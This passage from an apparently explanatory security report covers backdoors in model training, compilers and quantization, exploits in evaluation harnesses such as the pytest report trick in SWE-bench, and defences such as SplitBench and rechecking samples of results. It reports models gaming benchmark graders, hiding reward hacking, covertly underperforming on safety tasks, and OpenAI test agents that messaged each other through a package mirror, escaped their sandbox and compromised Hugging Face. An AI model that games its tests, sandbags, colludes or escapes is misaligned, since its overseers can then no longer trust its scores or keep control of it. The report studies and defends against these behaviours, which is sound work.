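The attacker has to get a and b right. If b is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will perform badly at its real task. The right values depend on data and a model that the attacker can't see, so the code has to find them during training. It calculates a separate gradient for each loss, g(task) and g(hidden), and chooses values of a and b, neither negative and together equal to 1, that minimize the length of

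a × g(task) + b × g(hidden)

A small enough step based on the shortest combination reduces both losses, unless that combination is zero, in which case no small step can reduce both at once. This method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, already existed for training one model on several tasks.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on image models and on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The last two columns give accuracy without and with the attack.

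| Task | Trigger | Hidden behavior | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy on the hidden behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognize objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognize objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
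| Read two-digit numbers | Pattern of pixels | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The film-review attack is the most worrying case for a language model. The attacker doesn't have to alter the input, because anyone who mentions the director Ed Wood sets off the backdoor. Few of the test reviews contained his name, so the model's overall score hardly changed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that a similar backdoor could affect software that screens résumés.

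The language model had 82 million parameters and chose between two answers. Modern laboratories train far larger models to produce open-ended text, so we can't infer from these percentages how often the attack would work on those models. The results do show that an attacker can write malicious code in advance that adapts to the training run.

### How the attack avoids notice

The second loss requires extra computation, so training takes longer and uses more memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead by attacking only 10% of the batches and replacing half of the examples in each. The code can also wait to attack until the loss falls below a threshold. They argue that most users couldn't detect the remaining slowdown because they don't know how long training should take. That is probably less true of a large laboratory, which pays for thousands of processors and has a strong reason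 to investigate a drop in speed.

Other defenses examine the model for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that makes the model give the same answer to every image. The attackers can add a third loss that trains the model to resist small patches. With this addition, Neural Cleanse found only a large patch, as it does in a clean model, and the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on the real task fell by 0.9 percentage points. A similar addition defeated SentiNet, which looks for the part of an image that the model relies on most.

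The paper says that blind attacks can evade "any known defense", but this refers to the defenses of the time, and the researchers tested one representative of each of three types. They also acknowledge that someone who reads the altered source code can find the attack. In three popular PyTorch repositories they examined, the automated tests for the loss checked only its shape (how many numbers it contained and in what arrangement), which poisoning does not change.

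### Backdoors from a compiler

Reviewing the training code doesn't help against an attack made after training has finished. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it translates, even though their source code looks clean. *ImpNet* applied the idea to neural networks, and a later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), calls it the modern analogue of Thompson's attack.

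Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models. Their version leaves the model's weights unchanged but adds a few operations that search the input for a trigger and, if they find it, replace the model's answer with the attacker's. In one demonstration, a model that detects harmful text flagged a violent threat but passed a similar one in which the word "and" appeared at certain intervals. The trigger had seven intervals of up to nine words or word fragments each, so 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns were possible. The chosen pattern did not occur in a copy of Wikipedia, so an ordinary test set would be very unlikely to contain it.

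The attack worked every time and did not affect accuracy on clean inputs. It can be this reliable because the backdoor is ordinary program code and doesn't have to be learned. The attacker needs control of the compiler, and might get it by persuading a laboratory to install an altered copy, or by contributing a module for new hardware to an open-source compiler and hiding the backdoor in it. A laboratory that downloads a compiled model is also trusting whatever compiler its publisher used.

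Inspecting the compiled program is laborious. The researchers found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000 lines. Some of the added functions had names that hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove those names. The researchers also considered running every input twice, once with slight random noise that would destroy the trigger, and comparing the answers. That doubles the computation needed to run the model, and a better-designed trigger might survive the noise.

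### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to backdoor a model using an unaltered compiler. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers combine and reorder operations to save time, which changes the rounding. In initial tests on ordinary models, the differences were tiny, and each compiled model gave the same answers as the original on all 100 inputs sampled for it.

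An attacker who trains and publishes a model can exploit these differences. They design a trigger that brings a value inside the network very close to a threshold, so that the value stays below it in the original model but crosses it in the compiled one. They then train the later layers to give the answer they want when the value crosses the threshold.

The researchers tried this on six image models with three compilers, on CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6–100% of images, while the original and compiled models still agreed on at least 99.9% of clean images. It also worked about 99% of the time on two small language models used for classification. The attacker could also make the trigger work only with a chosen compiler and type of processor.

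Chen and colleagues also tested 100 popular models from Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs on which the model's answer changed after compilation. Nobody is known to have planted these. The researchers searched for inputs on which the model's two leading answers were almost tied, so a tiny difference could change the result. This confirms that compilation doesn't perfectly preserve a model's behavior, but it is weak evidence that popular models are dangerous.

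Quantization creates a similar vulnerability. It stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. A model's author can choose weights that become harmful only after this rounding. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors of this kind that need no special prompt. A laboratory that tested only the full-precision model would miss them, but testing the quantized version might reveal them.

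Laboratories should therefore run their safety tests on the exact version they will deploy. This is less effective against the attacks of Clifford and Chen, in which the deployed version also behaves well until someone supplies the trigger. Many detectors don't work on that version either, because they need gradients, which a compiled model usually can't calculate.

### The ByteDance case

Researchers carried out all of these attacks in their own experiments. The ByteDance intern case involved a real company's training jobs, but public accounts of it mix confirmed facts with allegations and rumor.

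ByteDance has confirmed the interference and the intern's dismissal in August 2024. According to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, the company said that the affected jobs belonged to a research project of its commercial technology team, and that it had informed the intern's university and industry associations.

The code tampering and its motive are allegations from ByteDance's lawsuit. According to TechNode, the company claims that the tampering took place in June and July and disrupted the research project but no official projects. Besides damages, ByteDance wants a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a court in Beijing's Haidian District accepted the suit. Acceptance means that the court agreed to hear the case and doesn't imply that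 it believed the allegations.

ByteDance rejected the wider rumors, which also included losses of millions of dollars, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. The company had an interest in playing down the harm. Its own claim for damages suggests that the harm was not trivial, although a sum demanded in court is not a measured loss. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit. Press coverage dates from around the filing in late 2024, and the outcome remains unclear.

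The accounts describe disrupted jobs, which a team will eventually notice because the work fails. None describes a model that seemed to work normally but had a hidden behavior.

### Google's misapplied penalty

Accidents can show how strongly a model reacts to a small error in the training software. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes use shortcuts to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that reasons in writing before it answers often mentions the shortcut, so developers can look for it in the written reasoning.

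*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

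Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. The evidence came from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

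An attacker who could edit the reward code might cause the same damage by changing a few lines, and a reviewer could easily mistake the change for an honest error. The accident supports the fear that small changes can have serious effects, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could cause them. Google's own staff had set up the run, while an outsider would have to reach the reward code, understand it well enough to predict the result, and keep the change in place through code review and weeks of training. The accident also produced a general tendency to conceal shortcuts, which is easier to cause than a particular behavior chosen in advance.

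Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can choose the behavior that tampering adds to a model, at least in small models. In the package attacks of 2026, outsiders ran code on AI developers' machines. An outsider could plausibly use such access to add a chosen behavior to a model. But none of these cases shows an outsider deliberately corrupting a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The ByteDance case involved an insider, and the company denied any effect on its large models. The package attackers' known aims were credentials and money.

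The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor is harder to notice than a disrupted training job. The attacker designs it to pass the laboratory's tests. Investigators also can't confirm or rule out tampering by repeating the run and comparing the weights, because the weights differ each time even without tampering.

### Checks on a training run

The easiest check is a better test of the loss function. Staff can run it on a fixed batch and a fixed checkpoint and compare the result with a value from separately written code. They should use a checkpoint from late in training, because malicious code that activates only when the loss is low would do nothing in a test on an untrained model.

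Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the framework's record of the operations that produced the loss. If malicious code adds a second loss, the model must process extra inputs, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would examine and sign a correct graph, and the training software would compare the actual graph with it at every step, because an attack can succeed even if it affects only some steps. Counting calls to the loss function would not be enough, because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling that function.

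The researchers built a prototype of this check. It assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and can't tamper with the trusted graph. Malware that entered through a startup hook might also be able to alter the checking program. The check would miss reordered data or a false reward, since the operations could stay the same while the numbers changed.

Repeating a short part of the run would cover more of the process. Staff could take a saved checkpoint, repeat the next few updates on a separate machine from recorded batches, and compare the weights. For reinforcement learning, they could reuse the model's recorded answers and recalculate the rewards. The weights wouldn't match exactly, but the normal differences should be much smaller over a few updates than over a whole run. Staff would have to choose the sections unpredictably and measure how much variation is normal. An attacker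 might still hide a very small change within that variation. The second machine also needs software from a separately checked source, because a malicious library installed on both machines could alter both results in the same way.

A compiler needs its own check because it runs after training ends. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject compiled models from outside and compilers whose code they can't verify. Someone has to read the source code line by line, because automated analysis looks for programming errors and a deliberately inserted backdoor need not contain any. A laboratory can make this more manageable by supporting fewer types of hardware and, after one full review, checking only the changes in each new version.

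## How an evaluation can report a false score

Laboratory staff learn what a model can do mostly from evaluation harnesses. Many harnesses score a model's work using files and programs that the model could have changed during the test, so a laboratory can train a model exactly as intended and still be wrong about what it can do.

### From a task to a recorded score

DeepSWE is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. One of its tasks concerns ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to add a feature so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which asks for every second letter, returns "ace". Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, use this task to explain how grading works and how it can fail. A typical run has six steps, and at each one the harness makes an assumption that the agent may be able to break:

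1. The harness starts a container with the project's code and gives the agent its instructions. It assumes that the agent can't find the expected answers.
2. The agent edits files and runs commands until it finishes or runs out of time. The harness assumes that the tests, and the programs they depend on, stay as they were.
3. The harness leaves the agent's work in place or copies it to a new container. It assumes that the work contains only a solution.
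4. A test script runs the modified ABS interpreter on several expressions and compares the results with the expected ones. It assumes that the interpreter only evaluates expressions, and that no test leaves anything behind that could affect the next.
5. The tests produce a report or a score, and the harness reads it. It assumes that the tests wrote it.
6. The harness records a pass or a failure and averages the results over all tasks. It assumes that a crash or a missing report can't help the agent.

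Agents have already broken several of these assumptions without anyone telling them to. Houlamy and colleagues cite cases recorded by METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities. One model searched the running program's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated. Another replaced the evaluator with a program that accepted everything. Some agents look for answers outside the test environment, as in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

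Step 4 is the hardest to secure. The harness has to run the interpreter to test it, and the agent's code can then act inside the tests even though the agent has stopped. If the grader is a language model, it also has to read text that the agent wrote, which could contain a prompt injection.

### Inflated and suppressed scores

A false score can be inflated (higher than the model's work deserves) or suppressed (lower). Which is dangerous depends on the test. If the model gets points for refusing harmful requests, an inflated score makes it look safer than it is. If it gets points for breaking into computers or planning the production of a toxin, a suppressed score may lead the laboratory to conclude that the model lacks the ability and release it without safeguards.

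Most research on harness security deals with inflated scores, and its defenses don't always work against scores that are too low. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives no credit to an agent that crashes the grader or exhausts its memory. Houlamy and colleagues also count most crashes and timeouts as failures. This is sensible when an agent is trying to pass, but in a test of dangerous abilities, it means a crash can make the agent look harmless. An agent can also look harmless by deliberately giving wrong answers. In such tests, a laboratory should therefore report crashes separately from wrong answers and repeat the tasks that crashed.

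A person with access to the harness can directly lower a model's score by changing the grader or the stored results, even though the model still answers correctly.

### What BenchJack found

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code and finds where a tested model's output reaches the evaluator. It then searches for known kinds of flaw and builds an attack that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's normal starting procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

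The researchers had derived eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents. The examples in the table come from their audit.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent's work and the evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the submitted code and the tests in one container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
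| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs text that the agent wrote | AgentBench treats some answers as Python code |
| Prompt injection of the judge | A model used as a grader follows instructions in the answer | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| Weak string matching | The grader only looks for certain words or numbers | In WebArena, one long list of numbers answers many questions |
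| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader fails to check what it should | MLE-bench doesn't treat some crashes of its scoring code as failures |
| Trusting untrusted output | The harness accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in the agent's sandbox |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can do things that the task doesn't require | An AgentBench container can control other containers on its host machine |

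The second problem with AgentBench makes the first worse, because an answer that runs as code inside the evaluator could use the extra permission to take over the host machine.

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks and built a working attack on each benchmark. On nine of them, the attack got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary more, so an attack on one kind of task didn't work on the others. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and the few that affected the whole benchmark caused most of the score inflation.

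These results measure how far an attacker could distort the scores, not how far models have distorted them. BenchJack could study the evaluation code at length, which a model under test often can't. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a different audit, covering 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, in which an attacker who saw only the task description could cheat on 16% of the tasks. The audits used different benchmarks, but the attacker's knowledge probably explains much of the gap between their results. Many benchmarks are public, though, so their evaluation code may have been in a model's training data.

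### The flaw in SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real problems reported in software projects. For each report, the agent submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The harness applies the patch in a container, restores known test files to their original versions, and runs the tests, so an agent gains nothing by editing those files.

The harness doesn't remove new files, however. The program that runs the tests, pytest, automatically loads a certain kind of settings file if the project contains one, and code in that file can change how pytest reports results. An agent can include such a file in its patch and make pytest report every failure as a pass. Wang and colleagues did this with nine lines of code. The tests are still correct and unchanged, but the harness relies on a report from a process that also ran the agent's code.

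Deleting unexpected settings files would stop this attack, but the rest of the patch would still run in the same process as the tests and could interfere with the report in some other way.

### Patching a benchmark repeatedly

Wang and colleagues tested how well patches work by having a coding agent repair each benchmark and then running BenchJack again. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks. But after BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable.

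The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had improved: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. These benchmarks already isolated the agent from the evaluator better than the others did, so their remaining flaws were ordinary bugs that a programmer could fix one at a time. A small repair can't separate an agent and evaluator that share a process. A rate of zero also means only that BenchJack found no more attacks that worked, and the same coding agent, Claude Code, made both the attacks and the repairs.

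The researchers turned their findings into a checklist of 30 questions. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits empty answers. If the agent scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a flaw.

### How often models use the flaws

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 runs that had received full marks on five sets of benchmarks. Language models read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had earned the pass. They called a pass a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a specific trick and that the trick affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. Some other passes were unearned but innocent, such as one in which the agent put its tests in the wrong file and the grader didn't notice.

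Violations were most common on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers compared models from the same company on tasks that all the compared models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt on it was a violation:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
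| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In many of these cases, the agent had found the official solution in the project's history, which the container still held. The rise is consistent with more capable models finding more shortcuts. The fall in the newest models is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, but the choice of tasks explains only a small part of the drop, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Access to the internet and to the project's history also differed between runs, so the rate may have fallen because the newest models were more honest or because the answers were harder to reach.

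The labels are reasonably reliable, though the check was small. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs by hand and agreed on the exact label for 31. The language models gave the same label for all 31.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measured both how often agents used shortcuts and how much the shortcuts distorted scores. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and asked three things about each: whether the agent could reach a shortcut, whether it used the shortcut, and whether it got credit for the result. They found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. For some tasks they could also compare scores with and without the shortcut:

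G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

The gap G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so at the top of the range the shortcut accounted for a perfect score. These comparisons cover only cases where the agent had a shortcut, so they don't estimate how inflated benchmark scores are on average.

An agent can earn a misleading score without breaking any rule. One task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best known solution, which uses 60 comparisons, was publicly documented. The agent submitted it with no sign of having searched for a solution itself, and the grader awarded full marks. Using a known solution is a sensible way to get a sorting network, but the score is little evidence of whether the agent could discover one.

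### Why a repaired task needs fresh attempts

A maintainer who finds a violation usually blocks the route the agent took and checks that the same commands no longer work. Luo and colleagues followed three repairs to see whether this is enough.

In one SWE-bench Pro task, the repair removed the solution from the project's history, and the recorded commands failed as expected. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container. When the researchers let agents try the task again, an agent found and read the copy in one of seven attempts. The researchers then removed the copy and had two models try the task four times each. One of those attempts passed honestly, and in none of them did a model access the hidden test.

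Another task asked for a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded a published description from a different website. Blocking those websites would have left others available, so the researchers cut off internet access entirely. Each model then tried the task three more times, and the only success was one attempt by Fable 5. That success showed that the task could be solved without downloading an answer, so it could still be useful as a measure of ability.

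Three tasks are too few to show how often repairs fail, but they show that a replayed attack can fail even when agents can still get the answer. Maintainers should therefore also run new attempts and check how the agents passed.

### Separating the agent, the tests and the answers

In November 2026, Houlamy and colleagues proposed a more thorough separation, SplitBench. It uses one environment for the agent and another for running the agent's code. A separate grader keeps the answers outside both and decides whether the work passes. The ABS task goes through SplitBench as follows:

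1. The agent changes the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out expressions there, but the results don't count.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed in the folders meant for the solution. It leaves out test files and anything the agent changed elsewhere.
3. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original project and builds the modified interpreter.
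4. The grader sends inputs such as "abcdef"[::2] to a fresh test environment without network access. It doesn't send the expected answer, "ace".
5. A small program called an adapter runs the interpreter on the inputs and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and isn't too large, since malformed data could attack the grader.
7. The grader compares the returned values with the answers it has kept, and records a pass or a failure.

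SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment, including the adapter. Even then, a false report that every test passed is useless, because the grader checks for the value "ace", not the word "passed". SplitBench also runs each group of tests in its own environment, which matters for a Terminal-Bench task that asks for one program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run both versions in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the C program before the C program runs.

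Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, including all but one of DeepSWE's 113, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the others needed something that can't be stored in files, such as a running service, or required the code to reach a certain speed. To check whether the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the researchers graded the same work with SplitBench and with the benchmark's own grader. The two agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the tests had crashed and the original grader had recorded a pass. In twelve more, the agent attempting the task had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored.

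### Which attacks still worked

The researchers then asked a model, Claude Opus 5.5, to pass each converted task without solving it. In the harder version of the experiment, the attacker could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 of them, or 75%. The other 42 passed for these reasons:

| Reason | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 33 |
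| The attacker knew or found published answers | 5 |
| The code faked the feature instead of implementing it | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 |

SplitBench keeps the benchmark's own weak tests unchanged, and separating the agent from the grader cannot fix them. In one task, the agent must count the tokens (the units of text a model reads) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker passed it by writing down every number below ten million.

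SplitBench also can't check how code produces the values it returns, so it can miss faked features. One task asked the agent to add statistical functions to a software library. The attacker's code passed the work to a different library that already had them, and the grader received correct values. Someone reading the stored files could spot the trick.

No attempt passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself. This is good evidence for the design, but it has some gaps. The researchers told the attacker not to try escaping from its container or attacking the network controls, partly because the model's own safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that old features still work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, it accepts the results of these tests as the test program reports them, so an agent could break an old feature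 and hide it.

In a second comparison, the converting agents wrote 429 attacks of their own. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. The researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected its attacks, which partly explains SplitBench's zero and makes the comparison less impressive than it looks. The 230 accepted attacks are still strong evidence that the original graders are easy to exploit.

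Models now write evaluation code as well as take the tests. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did weaker work, without disclosing it, on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The SplitBench conversions show no sign of sabotage, but they show that such code needs extensive review. A second agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, including security problems in 67. It still approved one in which a comment in the grading code revealed the answer.

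### What current harnesses separate

Houlamy and colleagues argue that other harnesses isolate the agent but leave each benchmark's developers to decide how far to isolate the grading. The harnesses' documentation mostly supports this.

Houlamy and colleagues say the scorers in Inspect AI, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run outside the sandbox, though a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. UK AISI likewise says that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, and UK AISI's *Sandboxing* lists scorers among the components that may need a sandbox to run code. The separation also depends on the sandbox type. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, the "local" type runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and developers should use it only if the evaluation is already inside another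 sandbox.

Harbor runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Harbor's *Overview* requires the test script to write the score to a file in the environment where the script runs, which by default is the agent's environment. In May 2026, Harbor (2026) added the option of running the tests in a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task's author lists. DeepSWE uses this option and Terminal-Bench 2.0 doesn't, according to Houlamy and colleagues.

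Running the tests in a separate sandbox prevents the agent from replacing the tools they use. It doesn't protect against submitted code that misbehaves during testing, because that code runs in the same sandbox as the tests and answers. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment that moved the tests to a clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. An attacker who could read the tests still succeeded in 63% of attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed running submitted code under an account with fewer permissions than the tests. This would hide the answers from the code if the container enforces those permissions, but each task's author has to opt in.

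Harbor's documentation also covers using a language model as the grader. After the agent finishes, Harbor supplies the key for the model's provider, and a script in the environment calls the model. If the agent worked in that same environment, a program it left running might be able to steal the key or alter the script. Task authors can give the agent and the tests different user accounts and restrict the network, but both measures are optional.

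METR's Task Standard, a format for packaging tasks, also relies on user accounts. In the 2024 version that Houlamy and colleagues examined, the scoring code runs in the agent's container under a different account. The agent can't easily edit the scoring code, but that code still measures files and programs that the agent controls.

A laboratory can make its evaluations harder to exploit without waiting for its harness to change. Thaman's benchmark keeps its grader outside the sandbox and recalculates the answers from data that the agent never sees. In one task, an agent was supposed to search a large log for certain records, but it copied the answers from a file in a neighboring folder. Measures such as removing that folder reduced the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. Most of the 13 models tested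 were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might find shortcuts that those models missed.

### Rechecking a sample of results

Securing the grader doesn't stop an attacker from changing the results afterwards. Suppose a test of dangerous abilities has 100 tasks, and the laboratory adds safeguards if a model solves at least 20% of them. If a model solves 24 but an attacker changes five of those passes to failures, the score falls to 19% and the laboratory doesn't add the safeguards. The other 95 results are genuine, and a score of 19% doesn't look suspicious.

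Staff can look for such changes by taking a random sample of the results and grading the stored work again with separate software. If they recheck n of the 100 results, the probability that they miss all five alterations is

C(95, n) / C(100, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 rechecks this is about 0.32, so they find at least one alteration with a probability of about 68%. To reach 95%, they have to recheck 45 results.

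If they are worried only about suppression, they can find an alteration with fewer rechecks. Every result altered in this way is among the 81 recorded failures, so they need to recheck only those. Rechecking 20 of the failures finds an alteration with a probability of about 77%, and rechecking 36 is enough for 95%.

Rechecking a sample of results is much less likely to catch tampering when the true score is close to the threshold. If the model had solved 20 tasks, the attacker would need to change only one result. Twenty rechecks out of 100 would find that change 20% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take 95 rechecks. When a score falls just short of a threshold, staff should regrade every recorded failure. This usually takes little work, since the agent doesn't have to do the tasks again. Staff should also regrade everything if they confirm even one alteration, whatever the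 score.

Rechecking a score works only if the stored evidence is intact and the second grader doesn't share the first one's fault. SplitBench keeps the evidence behind every decision so that staff can repeat the grading. An attacker who can also replace the evidence could make it match the false score, unless a signature made at the time of grading exposes the change. Staff should also choose the sample of results to recheck after the results are final, so that an attacker can't tamper only with results outside it.

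A model that failed on purpose would pass this check, because its stored answers really are wrong. Staff could look for deliberate failure by comparing the model's results on the dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

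## When a test environment fails to contain the model being tested

Keeping the grader outside the sandbox protects a score only if the model stays in it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes with no direct internet connection reached the internet through an internal package mirror and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

### Why a sealed sandbox still needs services

An agent that writes software often needs libraries that its sandbox doesn't already have. A laboratory that runs thousands of tasks can't easily predict every library they will need, so it connects the sandbox to a package mirror. The sandbox also needs a connection to the model, which usually runs on other machines, and sometimes to a practice target or a cache of web pages.

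Each of these services accepts requests from code that the laboratory doesn't trust. If that code takes over a service, it gains the service's access. A package mirror is especially risky because it usually has an internet connection, stores files and serves many machines. An agent might use it to reach outside addresses, leave messages for other agents, or replace software that other machines will install. The mirror, its accounts and its network connections are therefore part of the sandbox's boundary.

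All three kinds of misuse occurred at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each test or training run had its own container, and separate controls limited the container's network access. The containers got their packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Some runs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI wanted to block unauthorized traffic and trace a model's network activity.

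Many runs used the same credential for the package mirror, Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents in different containers could see each other's downloads. They could also leave each other messages using only the permissions needed to install packages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A shared credential also makes it harder to trace an action to one run, or to cut off that run without interrupting the others.

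OpenAI emphasizes that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) puts more weight on the design, in which every supposedly isolated agent could reach the same networked component. This criticism is fair, because OpenAI couldn't have patched flaws nobody knew about but could have assumed that the mirror had some. It could have loaded the mirror with packages before the tests, disconnected it from the internet and given each run a read-only copy. Some tasks would then have failed for lack of a package, but the agents couldn't have used the mirror to escape or to leave messages.

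### The warnings before the intrusion

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally block such work.

The first warning came around May 26, during training, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages through the mirror and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

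By then, agents had held administrator access to the mirror for several hours. The test itself may have misled the staff, since a model taking a hacking test is supposed to scan and attack systems. The target was a better warning sign, because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network instead of their assigned practice systems.

The agents' activity overloaded the mirror, which stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the mirror. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had built a new mirror, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed the shared credential from new runs. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog.

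These repairs had some effect, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. OpenAI attributes the later intrusion to a different flaw in the mirror.

OpenAI had treated the problem as a broken server and fixed the part that broke. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message exchange or understand its importance, even though responders had identified it on June 27. With that information, they would have had a stronger reason to keep the tests off until the agents no longer shared an internet-connected mirror.

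### Detection and containment

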